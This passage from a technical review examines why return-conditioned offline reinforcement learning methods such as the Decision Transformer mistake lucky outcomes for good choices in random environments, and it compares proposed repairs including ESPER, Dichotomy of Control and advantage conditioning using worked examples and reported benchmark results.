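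| Policy | Chance of gambling | Average return | Chance of getting −15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | 50% | −2.00 | 25% |
| Exponential conditioning | 96% | −4.79 | 48% |
| KL-penalized maximization | 0.25% | 0.99 | 0.12% |

Conditioning does worse here than plain copying, and it is about 400 times as likely as the maximizer to produce the disastrous result. This happens although its actions stay slightly closer to the behaviour policy, with a KL divergence of 0.54 nats against 0.68 for the maximizer. So conditioning can be less safe than maximization when chance affects the result.

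In p*, gambles lose only about twice in a billion tries, and the average return is 4.86. Producing results this good would require control of the coin, but a policy that copies only the actions in p* gets an ordinary coin.

### Optimism about the environment

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains this fault for decisions that extend over many steps. The tutorial covers control as inference, which treats choosing actions as working out what probably happened. It gives each step a yes-or-no variable meaning "this step was optimal", which is true with probability exp(r) for reward r. The policy then chooses each action according to how likely it is, given that every step from now on is optimal.

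The calculation runs backward from the end of the episode. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the probability that all remaining steps are optimal from state s, and Q(s, a) the same quantity after action a. With β = 1, they satisfy

V(s) = log Σ μ(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)), summed over actions,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))], averaged over next states s′.

If each action has only one possible next state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving Q = r + V(s′), as in ordinary planning. With several possible next states, the best one can dominate log E[exp(V)] even if it is very unlikely. For example, suppose an action leads to a state worth 20 once in a million tries and otherwise to a state worth 0. Its average value is 0.00002, but log E[exp(V)] is about 6.2, so the calculation ranks it above a guaranteed value of 6. Levine describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking.

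This happens because conditioning on success changes the model's beliefs about the environment as well as its choice of actions. If an episode went well, chance events probably went in the agent's favour. Levine shows that the calculation in effect lets the agent adjust the environment's odds in its own favour, with a penalty for each departure from the true odds. An agent that could do this even slightly would sensibly remove the rare catastrophes from risky actions, but a real agent can't change the odds, so the catastrophes happen at their usual rate.

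Marks's appendix has the same problem. To turn the weighting of whole episodes into a rule for single actions, Marks suggests choosing each action in proportion to its base probability times the expected exponential of the total reward. A commenter noted that this is close to the calculation in Levine's tutorial, and warned that such an agent in effect assumes the best next state will always occur, however improbable.

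The size of the error depends on the spread of the returns and on β. In units of return, conditioning values an action at β · log E[exp(R/β)], where R is the return that follows it. If R follows a bell curve, this equals

average of R + (variance of R) / (2β).

With β = 1, an action whose returns average 0 with a standard deviation of 3 is therefore valued as highly as a sure 4.5. A larger β shrinks the bonus for variance, but it also leaves the policy closer to plain copying. In the choice between the sure reward and the gamble, conditioning starts to prefer the sure reward only when β exceeds about 6.1. At β = 10 it still gambles 46% of the time, against 35% for penalized maximization. As β approaches zero, the maximizer stops gambling altogether and the conditioned policy always gambles. Putting more pressure on the two methods therefore drives them apart. (Reversing the sign inside the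 exponential gives a pessimistic formula, which penalizes variance.)

### Levine's remedy

Levine's correction is to hold the environment's odds fixed and look for the policy whose real episodes come closest to p*. The KL divergence to p* then no longer contains any term for changing the odds, because the real episodes and the behaviour policy's episodes share the same ones. What remains is the expected return minus a penalty for departing from the base actions. The calculation for each action becomes

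Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

with an ordinary average in place of the optimistic one. Applied to the gamble, it gives 0.25%.

This corrected method is KL-penalized reward maximization. (Levine's version assumes that all actions are equally likely beforehand, so the penalty appears as a bonus for acting randomly.) In an environment with chance, the standard way to make this kind of conditioning safe is therefore to return to maximizing expected reward, with a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. This loses some of the simplicity that made conditioning attractive, because someone now has to estimate the average reward for each action rather than just predict which actions came before good results.

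Chance can affect the result even when a language model writes the whole text, because raters disagree. In two large RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. Suppose that every rater gives one answer a 7, while half of them give another answer a 10 and the other half give it a 1. If developers label each text with a single person's rating and condition exponentially with β = 1, starting from equal odds, the model picks the divisive answer 91% of the time, although its average rating is only 5.5. A model trained by penalized maximization of the average rating picks it 18% of the time, and so does a conditioned model if the developers label each answer with its average rating before training.

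## The case that conditioning mistakes luck for skill

A policy that aims for one fixed return goes wrong on the same gamble as exponential conditioning. It copies the actions from every record with that return, including those where the return came from luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed this in *You Can't Count on Luck* with an example small enough to work out by hand, then tested whether trained networks make the same mistake.

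### A gamble that more data cannot correct

The example is a single choice among three actions. The first pays −5 on average. The second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third pays 1 every time. The behaviour policy picks each action a third of the time, so copying it earns about −2.17 on average.

Suppose a user requests a return of 1. Out of 600 recorded episodes, 200 take the sure action and all of them return 1. Another 200 take the second action, and 100 of those return 1. The remaining 200 take the first action, which never returns exactly 1. The selected records therefore contain 300 episodes, and a third of them gambled. The ideal outcome-conditioned policy gambles equally often, and its average return is

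⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

This is a large improvement on copying, but the policy was conditioned on a return of 1 and could have achieved it every time. More episodes would not help, because the proportions would stay the same even with 600 million, and a bigger network would only match them more exactly.

No other target helps either. The sure action always returns 1, so any other target gives it a probability of zero. If the first action's average of −5 comes from even odds of 5 and −15, a target of 5 makes the policy choose that action every time and earn −5 on average.

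Selecting only the records that returned 1 removes the losses, so the second action always succeeds among those records. No policy could produce that set of episodes in the real environment, where the same action loses half the time.

### When a policy can hit its target every time

Paster and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. Call a target reliable if the conditioned policy reaches it in every episode. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfect model and a policy that remembers the whole episode so far. It holds that a target is reliable if and only if knowing that an episode reached it reveals nothing extra about the environment's draws:

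P(next state | history, action, target reached) = P(next state | history, action).

Conditioning on a return of 1 fails this test. The second action yields 1 half the time overall, but it always yielded 1 in the episodes that reached the target.

To see why the condition is enough, compare the probability of an episode when the policy runs with its probability among the selected records. Both are products over the steps. When the policy runs, each step contributes

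π(action | history, z) × P(next state | history, action),

and among the selected records, each step contributes

π(action | history, z) × P(next state | history, action, z reached).

The action terms are identical, because the policy learned them from the selected records. If the condition holds, the environment terms are identical too, so the policy produces the same mix of episodes as the selected records. Every selected record reached the target, so the policy always reaches it.

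For the other direction, Paster and colleagues start from a policy that always reaches its target. Learning that one of its episodes reached the target then adds no information. They conclude that the target must also be uninformative in the original records. This does not follow, because the policy's episodes can differ from the recorded ones.

A courier service provides a counterexample. On half of all days the roads are clear and every van arrives on time. On the other half traffic is jammed, and a van arrives on time only if its driver takes a reckless shortcut along the pavement, which the recorded drivers did in 1 jam out of 1,000. A policy conditioned on punctuality takes the shortcut in every jam, so it is always on time and the target is reliable. But only about 0.1% of the punctual records involve a jam, so punctuality is strong evidence that the roads were clear.

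Reliability requires only that, whatever the environment does, the records still contain some way to reach the target. The theorem's condition is stronger, since it also makes the policy's episodes match the selected records. The proposed repair, which conditions on expected returns, relies only on the fact that this condition is sufficient for reliability.

An earlier version of the theorem had a different error. Its condition covered only the latest state and action, and Mengjiao Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. Paster and colleagues then extended the condition to the whole history, although they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

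### How large the shortfall can be

Few real environments are perfectly predictable, so it matters how quickly the method degrades as chance enters. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit for nearly deterministic environments, where ε is again the largest chance of an unusual result. An episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and α is the lowest frequency with which the records reach the requested return from any starting state. If the target falls by each reward as it arrives, then

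requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

The factor H² appears because an unusual result can happen at any of H steps and can reduce the return by up to H. The 1/α term comes from selecting only the episodes that reached the target. If luck can produce the target in 0.5% of episodes and only 1% reach it, half of the selected episodes may owe their result to luck.

In a ten-step task with ε = 0.001 and a highest possible return of 10, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 for a target that one episode in ten reaches. For a target that one episode in a hundred reaches, the limit is 10.2. The return can't fall short by more than 10, so the guarantee rules nothing out, even though the environment behaves as expected 99.9% of the time.

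If the target is well chosen, the gap between the conditioned policy and the best possible one has nearly the same limit, with 3 in place of 2. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound the error from learning on a finite set of records. Unlike the error from luck, which more data does not reduce, this error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

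Three one-step examples show that the limit is close to the best possible. Take ε = 0.01 in each.

In the first example, the only action gives a reward of 1 in 1% of tries and nothing otherwise. A user who requests a reward of 1 gets 0.01 on average. The policy makes no mistake, because it has no choice, but the request didn't realistically describe what it could deliver.

In the second example, one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and the other gives 1 in 1% of tries and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy uses both equally. Because the first action never gives exactly 1, a policy conditioned on a reward of 1 always chooses the second action, and its average reward is 0.01. Requesting 0.99 solves the problem, if the user knows to request it.

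In the third example, no target return produces the best policy. The good action returns 1 in 99% of tries and 0 otherwise, but the behaviour policy chooses it only 1% of the time. The bad action, chosen 99% of the time, returns 1 in only 1% of tries. In 10,000 episodes, the good action wins 99 times out of 100 and the bad action wins 99 times out of 9,900. Since each action accounts for half the wins, a policy conditioned on winning picks each half the time. It averages 0.5, whereas always choosing the good action would average 0.99. Conditioning on a return of 0, the only other target in the data, leads to the bad action almost every time. The policy conditioned on winning falls 0.5 short of its target of 1, which is within the limit of about 0.525.

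### Failures in predictable environments

Luck can also come from the behaviour policy's own later choices. An action may look good because the policy happened to follow it with good moves, or bad because the policy usually followed it with poor ones. The four-state environment that takes exponentially many episodes to learn has this problem, even though its rewards and transitions are deterministic.

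The better first action leads to a state where one action earns 1 per step, but the behaviour policy takes that action only 10% of the time. The worse first action leads to a state where the rewarded action earns only 0.5, but the behaviour policy takes it half the time. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and the user requests a return of 5. To earn 5 on the better branch, the behaviour policy must take the rewarded action five times in a row, which happens once in 100,000 tries. On the worse branch, it must take the rewarded action ten times in a row, which happens once in 1,024 tries. Records with a return of 5 therefore come from the worse branch about 98 times as often as from the better one.

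Only requesting a return above 10 rules out the worse branch, and such a return occurs at most about once in ten billion episodes. A value-based learner avoids this problem because it can learn the result of each action separately. It needs records of all eight combinations of state and action, but it does not need an episode in which everything went right.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation where a point moves across a plane toward a central goal. The records came from 100 random walks that drifted toward the top right, and only the reward changed between the three tests. When reward rose gradually near the goal, the conditioned networks did well, although a value-based learner did better. When only the goal paid a reward, they did poorly. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, they could not obtain a positive return, because a random walk that reached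 the goal usually spent longer in the ring.

They also tested whether trained networks could stitch parts of different episodes together. A small network that receives only the current state succeeded when the usual recorded behaviour happened to lead to a useful junction. It failed after the researchers added records that went in a different direction from the same start. The Decision Transformer failed both times because it also receives the earlier part of the episode, and no recorded episode had the required beginning and end. According to *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), a policy can do no better than the best recorded episode if its target return occurs in the data and is reduced by each reward it receives.

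On standard benchmarks, value-based methods usually beat conditioning, with the widest gaps in mazes where the recorded behaviour was very random. Conditioning did well on a task with a simulated hand and a pen, which had only 25 human demonstrations of fairly high quality. Some value-based learners were unstable with so little data, but they recovered on a version with 5,000 expert demonstrations. None of these tasks involved a random environment, so poor results on them do not show that a policy mistook a lucky draw for a good choice. Paster and colleagues tested for that mistake more directly.

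### Tests in games and traffic

Paster and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer on their gambling example, on Connect Four and on a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048. They compared it with a smaller conditioned network and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-based method designed to give low estimates to actions that are rare in the data. These are the average returns from their results tables, out of a maximum of 1 on each task.

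| Task | Decision Transformer | Small conditioned network | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The gambling results fit the theory. The ideal policy earns −0.17, and both networks' scores differed from that by no more than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.25.

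In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to use the rightmost column when it should. Half of the records came from a nearly perfect player, and the other half from a player who always stacked pieces on the right and hoped the opponent would not block. Suppose the nearly perfect player wins every game and the stacker wins one in five. Then a sixth of the winning records come from the stacker, and a policy conditioned on winning will start by stacking on the right about a sixth of the time, even though this usually loses.

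The reported Connect Four results disagree. The text puts the Decision Transformer's best average return at no more than 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games, but the main results table gives 0.8, or a 90% win rate if there are no draws. The text may describe the smaller network, for which the appendix gives a similar return of 0.24, but the paper doesn't confirm this. The difference matters because the Decision Transformer does better than CQL if its return is 0.8 but much worse if it is 0.2. Both figures fall short of perfect play, which guarantees the first player a win.

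The 2048 result is clearer. The player earns 1 for building a tile worth 128. The game places new tiles at random, so a half-finished game can succeed through good planning or lucky tiles. The Decision Transformer won a little under 60% of its games. Paster and colleagues then varied its training data from 5% of the records to all 5 million steps. The extra data did not improve its results, as the theory predicts when the error comes from luck in the records rather than a shortage of them.

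Paster and colleagues designed the tasks in these tests to expose the fault, and used three training runs per method. By 2025 other researchers treated the fault as established. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) lists failure in highly random environments as one of the Decision Transformer's two major problems.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a more alarming case in simulated driving. A car follows another along a straight road for ten seconds. The leading car is equally likely to brake hard at the last possible moment or to speed away, and the following car can't tell which will happen. The following car earns reward for distance and loses 100 if it crashes. The records came from controllers that varied in aggressiveness, some of which crashed.

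| Policy | Average return | Episodes without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return requested | 28.5 | 50% |
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, best controller's average requested | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by trial | 73.4 | 100% |
| Best controller in the records | 78.6 | 100% |

When conditioned on the highest recorded return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. The highest returns came from aggressive drivers who met a leading car that sped away, so conditioning on them amounted to assuming that the road would stay clear. A lower target removed the crashes and still beat plain imitation. However, Villaflor and colleagues could find the best target only by trying several in the simulator, and a cautious developer hopes to avoid such trial and error with a real car. They also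 considered the best target's value arbitrary.

Results in more realistic driving were mixed. On one set of town routes, the Decision Transformer with the maximum target completed 92.0% of its trips, compared with 95.3% for imitation, but its results varied so much between training runs that the difference may mean little. On a harder set that included motorways and lane changes, the Decision Transformer with the same kind of target had 1.7 collisions per kilometre, compared with 4.6 for imitation.

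Random results don't always make conditioning fail. In Rawat's pricing simulation, customer demand was random, yet the conditioned models came close to the best achievable return when the records came from a sensible pricing rule. The requested return was about 184, close to the best policy's average, so reaching it did not require unusually lucky sales. Most recorded prices were also reasonable, which limited the harm from imitating a lucky record.

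In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) randomly disturbed the movements of simulated robots. With moderate disturbances and good training data, the Decision Transformer lost about as much performance as CQL. With stronger disturbances and poorer data, CQL held up better. The experiment measures how well a policy copes with surprises. It doesn't test whether conditioning mistakes luck for skill, because the researchers added the disturbances only after training, so the training data contained no lucky ones.

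### A higher success rate with a lower return

Russo (2026) gives the best reply to these criticisms in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Russo proves that when success is a yes-or-no event, a policy conditioned exactly on success succeeds at least as often as the behaviour policy, even when chance affects the result.

The argument starts from a single state. Let Q(a) be the success rate after action a when the behaviour policy continues from there, and let V be the average success rate over its actions. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each action by Q(a)/V. If the policy makes this one change and then continues as before, its success rate becomes

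Σ μ(a) · Q(a)² / V = V · (1 + variance of Q / V²).

A variance can't be negative, so the success rate can't fall. Making the same kind of change at every later state can only add to the gain. Russo calls the variance term action-influence, because it measures how much the choice of action affects success. It also equals how far the policy moves from the recorded behaviour, measured by χ² divergence, which grows quickly when a policy favours actions that were rare in that behaviour.

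On this account, conditioning usually fails because it changes behavior too little. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the records use both equally, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. The example in which no target solves the problem can be read the same way. Conditioning raised the success rate there from about 2% to 50%, a large improvement on the records but well short of 99%.

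However, Russo's guarantee covers the event that the user requests, which may not be what the user wants. In the three-action gamble, where the worst action pays either 5 or −15, requesting 5 raises the chance of getting 5, as Russo proves it will, from one in six to one in two. But it also lowers the average return from −2.17 to −5.

Russo examines how conditioning can mistake luck for skill, using 100 actions with rewards between 0 and 1. One action is consistently good and averages 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 and often yield rewards close to 0 or 1. Success means a reward above some threshold. Moderately high thresholds help the policy find the good action and work better than weighting every record in proportion to its reward. Very high thresholds make the policy worse than copying the recorded actions.

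A typical erratic action in this example shows the reversal. The good action yields a reward above 0.9 in 58% of tries, compared with 20% for the erratic action. But it yields a reward above 0.99 in only 1.5% of tries, compared with 6.4% for the erratic action. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore favors the erratic action over the good one. This supports the earlier advice to request good but ordinary results, although the courier example shows that such requests are not safe in every respect.

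### A reckless act that the records barely show

Russo also concludes that exact conditioning cannot "induce dangerous distribution shift". This is true if "dangerous" means lowering the success rate, but an action can succeed and still cause harm that the success label doesn't measure. The 1/q bound was attractive because it also applied to unmeasured harm, but it can fail completely when chance affects the result.

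Out of a million of the courier service's deliveries, half have clear roads and arrive on time. The other 500,000 hit a traffic jam, and in 500 of those the driver takes the reckless shortcut and arrives on time. The base rate of recklessness is therefore 500 in a million, or 0.05%.

The share of punctual deliveries is q = 500,500 / 1,000,000, or about 50%, so under the bound any act can become at most twice as common. The selected records are within this limit. Only 500 of the 500,500 are reckless deliveries, about 0.1%, so an inspector reading them would see almost nothing but vans on clear roads.

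Now let the policy drive. When the roads are clear it behaves normally. When it meets a jam, Bayes' rule gives the shortcut a probability of

0.001 × 1 / 0.001 = 1,

because every punctual driver in a jam took it. Jams happen on half of all days, so the policy drives recklessly on half of its deliveries. That is 1,000 times the base rate, where the bound had promised a factor of 2.

The proof of the bound relied on a cancellation between steps that holds only without chance. In the courier's case, the jam cuts the probability of success from 50% to 0.1% before the driver does anything. The policy then behaves as if it had been conditioned on a one-in-a-thousand result from the start. Jams are rare in the selected records because most drivers who met one arrived late, but they are as common as ever in the real world. Russo makes the same distinction between successful records and the policy's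 own episodes, writing that the policy "cannot re-create the luck".

Russo's measure of distance detects the change but greatly understates its size on the road, because it weights each situation by how often it appears in the successful records. In a jam, the χ² divergence between the policy and the drivers is 1/0.001 − 1 = 999. Jams make up only 0.1% of the successful records, so the weighted total is about 1, which matches the doubling of punctuality from about 50% to 100%. The total would be about 500 if jams were weighted by how often the policy actually meets them.

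A less ambitious request doesn't fix the problem. Suppose jams occur on only 1% of days, so that 99% of recorded deliveries are punctual. Punctuality is then about the most ordinary thing to ask for, and the bound allows an increase of barely 1%. The policy still takes the shortcut in every jam, so recklessness rises from 0.001% of deliveries to 1%, again by a factor of 1,000. This factor depends on how rare the shortcut was among drivers in a jam, and the overall success rate doesn't affect it.

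The problem could be less severe in practice. If the records included an ordinary way to arrive on time during a jam, such as a side street that 10% of drivers used, the policy would take that route about 99% of the time. A trained network might also learn little from 500 reckless deliveries among half a million others and keep driving normally. A developer could lower the request whenever bad luck made it hard to meet, but would need an estimate of the chance of success in each situation, which plain conditioning does not provide.

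A policy that maximized punctuality would also take the shortcut in every jam, so conditioning offers no more protection than maximization in this case. KL-penalized maximization can do considerably better. If a punctual delivery gets a reward of 1, a late one gets 0, and the penalty weight β is 1, the penalized maximizer takes the shortcut in about 0.27% of jams. It would take the shortcut in half of them only if the developer reduced β to about 0.14.

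## The case that conditioning can be repaired with expected returns

Conditioning copies lucky gambles because a recorded return depends on both the actor's choices and chance. One repair is to relabel each episode before training with the return that the actor's behaviour earns on average. In the three-action gamble, every episode with the sure action gets the label 1. Episodes with the other two actions get −2.5 and −5, whether they won or lost. A request for 1 then leads only to the sure action.

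The rest of the method can stay the same, but it needs estimates of average returns, and a long episode rarely happens twice. Some researchers group similar episodes and average their returns. Others learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from each situation.

### Grouping episodes without using luck

Paster and colleagues call their repair ESPER, short for "environment-stochasticity-independent representations". Following their theorem on reliable targets, ESPER groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group does not help predict what the environment does next. Each group then resembles recordings of a single policy, with good and bad luck in their usual proportions.

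1. A grouping network reads each episode and assigns it to a group g.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each group.
3. An ordinary outcome-conditioned policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state and this average.

In the first phase, the grouping network trains against another network that tries to predict the next state. They minimize these losses:

Grouping loss = −β_act · log p(aₜ | sₜ, g) + β_adv · log p(sₜ₊₁ | history, aₜ, g)

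Prediction loss = −log p(sₜ₊₁ | history, aₜ, g)

The log-probability of the next state appears in both the predictor's loss and the grouping network's loss, with opposite signs. Suppose the grouping network puts winning and losing gambles in separate groups. The predictor can then forecast every result with certainty, so the log-probability is 0. If a group instead mixes wins and losses evenly, the log-probability falls to ln 0.5, or about −0.69, which lowers the grouping loss. The grouping network therefore learns to put wins and losses of the same gamble in the same group.

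That term alone would allow everything to be put in one group. The first term prevents this by rewarding groups that help predict the actor's choices. For example, giving each of the three actions its own group raises the log-probability of the recorded action from ln(1/3), about −1.10, to 0. The weights β_act and β_adv balance the two terms.

ESPER's best average return was 1.0 on the gamble, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on 2048. It matched CQL on the gamble, beat CQL on both games, and beat the Decision Transformer on all three tasks, whichever of the Decision Transformer's two reported Connect Four scores is correct. ESPER's results also matched the requested target more closely, and changing the target varied its win rate on 2048 from 30% to 80%.

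Paster and colleagues also trained several versions of ESPER on the gamble with different settings. Versions whose groups helped the predictor forecast the next state earned less, as the theory implies. On nine sets of robot recordings without added chance, ESPER averaged about 64, the Decision Transformer 63 and CQL 64, so the repair did little or no harm to performance where it was not needed.

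Paster and colleagues list several limits of their method. It needs a reasonably good predictor of the environment, and training two networks against each other can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Many different groupings can fit the same records, so results can vary between runs. An average also does not reflect risk, so a certain return of 1 gets the same label as an even chance of 3 or −1.

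### Separating choices from chance

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, take their name from the Stoic distinction between what people can and cannot control. They condition the policy on z, a learned description of an episode's future. Training minimizes the usual imitation loss, −Σ log π(aₜ | history, sₜ, z), under two constraints:

MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0,

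MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0.

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent. The constraints therefore let the description z carry information about what the actor goes on to do, but not about which reward or state will follow an action. In practice, a penalty replaces the exact constraints. Another network is trained to distinguish the real reward and next state from randomly drawn ones, and z is penalized to the extent that it helps the network do so.

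The system samples many descriptions, estimates the average return V(z) for each, and gives the policy the description with the highest estimate, so the user does not have to choose a target return.

Yang and colleagues call a policy consistent for z if V(z) equals the average return the policy earns when given z. They prove that the policy is consistent if the constraints hold exactly, the environment behaves as it did in the records, and the networks make no errors. As in the proof for reliable targets, the constraints make the environment's probabilities in records with description z match its real probabilities. The policy therefore produces the same mix of episodes as those records, with the same average return.

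Consistency makes the forecast accurate but doesn't guarantee a good policy. If z is the same for every episode, both constraints hold, the policy copies all the recorded behavior, and V(z) correctly predicts a mediocre result.

Yang and colleagues criticize ESPER for ignoring chance in the rewards. This matters less for the published ESPER procedure, whose grouping network reads only states and actions. Yang and colleagues also point out that two groups with very different behaviour can have the same average return, so a policy asked for that average mixes the two behaviours. In theory the mixture still earns that average. Mixing is a greater risk for a robot controller that outputs a single number, because the average of swerving left and swerving right is driving straight ahead.

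The first experiment generalised the one-step example that no target return could solve, using 1,000 recorded choices between two slot-machine arms. The better arm pays 1 with probability 1 − p, but the behaviour policy pulls it only with probability p. At p = 0.1, return conditioning earns 0.5 on average, while always pulling the better arm earns 0.9. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result at every tested p from 0.1 to 0.5.

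In the second experiment, a walker crossed a frozen lake and sometimes slipped sideways. Each dataset contained 100 walks. When the recorded walker moved at random 30% of the time, Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer performed similarly. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. Dichotomy of Control also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with randomly disturbed movements, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot stitch together good parts of different episodes.

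### The 1/q bound under chance

The consistency proof also restores the 1/q bound, which can fail for ordinary conditioning when chance affects the result. Let P(τ) be the probability of episode τ in the records and P(z) the share of records with description z. Bayes' rule gives

P(τ | z) = P(τ) · P(z | τ) / P(z) ≤ P(τ) / P(z).

Under the constraints, the policy's episodes follow P(τ | z), so no episode or action within one can be more than 1/P(z) times as likely as it was in the records.

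In the courier example, conditioning on punctuality appeared to select about half the records but made the reckless shortcut 1,000 times as common. Half of the million deliveries met a jam, so a group that satisfies the constraints cannot consist mostly of deliveries on clear roads, because membership would then be evidence about the traffic. If the group contains the 500 reckless deliveries and no others that met a jam, it must also contain exactly 500 on clear roads.

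This group is always punctual and makes up 0.1% of the records. A policy conditioned on it still takes the shortcut in every jam, and recklessness still becomes 1,000 times as common. But the bound now gives the correct factor, 1/0.001 = 1,000, so a developer can see how extreme the request is. The other 999,000 deliveries are punctual half the time, and a policy conditioned on them never takes the shortcut.

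Choosing the description with the highest V(z) would pick the reckless group. A developer could instead set a minimum group size, which would work much like choosing q for a quantilizer. In the version Yang and colleagues tested, z is a list of 128 numbers, so a developer would have to estimate how unusual each description is.

### Learned values as labels

In *ACT*, Gao, Wu and colleagues label each action with its advantage, which is its expected return minus the average expected return from that state. They first train two networks to estimate these values, training each estimate to match the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state, a technique called bootstrapping. A transformer then learns to predict the recorded action from the history and the advantage. At run time, another network supplies a target advantage close to the highest recorded in similar states.

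Advantage labels also solve the one-step example that no target return could solve. The average success rate there is about 2%, and the good action wins 99% of the time, so its advantage is about +0.97, while the bad action's is about −0.01. Conditioning on an advantage of +0.97 selects the good action every time.

Gao and colleagues' method reached a 100% success rate on 2048, higher than ESPER's. It also beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots whose movements were randomly disturbed. Imitating the top 10% of episodes worked badly on these robots, and its scores fell sharply as training continued.

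The method makes a new request in every state, so the share of records at the start no longer limits unusual behaviour. In a traffic jam, the courier's shortcut has an advantage of about 0.999, and ordinary driving about −0.001. Requesting the highest advantage therefore selects the shortcut in every jam. Gao and colleagues used a milder setting, which with exact estimates would request an advantage of about 0.05. This is closer to the value for ordinary driving but matches no recorded action.

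Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, go further toward maximization. They train a Decision Transformer to minimize

imitation loss − α · Q(s, π(s)),

where Q is the estimated return after the policy's action and α sets its weight. At run time, the policy proposes actions for several target returns, and the system carries out the one with the highest Q. On nine standard sets of robot recordings, this method averaged 89.8, compared with 76.2 for the Decision Transformer and 80.6 for CQL. Those tasks had no added chance, so the gain does not show that the method separates luck from skill.

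Hu and colleagues state a theorem that their policy never takes an action absent from the records. But for continuous actions they use a squared-error imitation loss, which penalizes such actions without ruling them out. Suppose the only recorded steering angle in some state is 0.5, and estimated Q rises by 0.4 for each unit of steering. With α = 1, the training loss (squared error minus α times Q) is lowest at 0.7, which nobody recorded.

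### Dropping the request when chance dominates

In *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) condition on a requested return only where chance has little influence. They train one network to predict the return without the latest state and another to predict it with that state. If the two predictions differ greatly, the latest event probably changed the outcome in a way the driver did not control.

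The researchers mark those moments as uncertain and replace the return with a blank label, so the policy imitates the recorded driver. Elsewhere, they condition the policy on the rewards up to the next uncertain stretch. A separate model identifies uncertain moments while the car drives.

This could help the courier. A traffic jam sharply cuts the chance of punctuality, so exact predictors would mark it as uncertain. The policy would then copy ordinary drivers and take the shortcut in only 1 jam out of 1,000. But this protection ends with the uncertain stretch, so if the shortcut comes up later, the policy may already be conditioning on a high return again.

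Li and colleagues collected 30 hours of simulated driving from an automatic driver and tested the methods in a town that was not in the training data. The driving score combines progress, safety and comfort, and a higher infraction score means fewer violations.

| Method | Driving score | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 47.6 | 47.3 |
| CQL | 50.7 | 57.7 |
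| ESPER | 51.2 | 46.9 |
| Dichotomy of Control | 54.4 | 51.5 |
| Advantage conditioning | 55.2 | 53.2 |
| Uncertainty-aware model | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Recorded automatic driver | 75.3 | 77.5 |

Scores varied by several points across three training runs, so the small differences mean little. ESPER's infraction score was no better than the Decision Transformer's, although ESPER had almost solved the board games. Li and colleagues suggest that ESPER's adversarial training works poorly on long, complicated drives. Villaflor and colleagues' method, which plans for bad outcomes, had a higher infraction score of 70.7 but completed only 48.2% of its routes because it often stood still.

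### Does the return match the request?

A user who requests a moderate return may want exactly that, for example when setting up a computer opponent for a beginner. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) found that the Decision Transformer often fails to produce the requested return. When the model was trained on recordings of a four-legged robot, its returns differed greatly from every target tested. Most of its attention weight went to past states, and very little went to the target return.

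A modified network lets the target return directly affect how it processes each state and action. Compared with the Decision Transformer, it reduced the average gap between target and obtained return by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games. These standard tasks involve little or no chance. In a gamble, a network that follows the target more closely could copy lucky episodes more faithfully, because episodes are still labeled with their recorded returns.

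*Double Check My Desired Return* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Doctor that adds a value function. Doctor generates candidate actions for many target returns close to the requested one, then picks the action whose estimated value is nearest to the request. On three sets of robot recordings, this check reduced the average error from 26.2 to 16.2, from 12.9 to 10.4, and from 28.6 to 12.0. Control was still imperfect in a simple maze, where requests for 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

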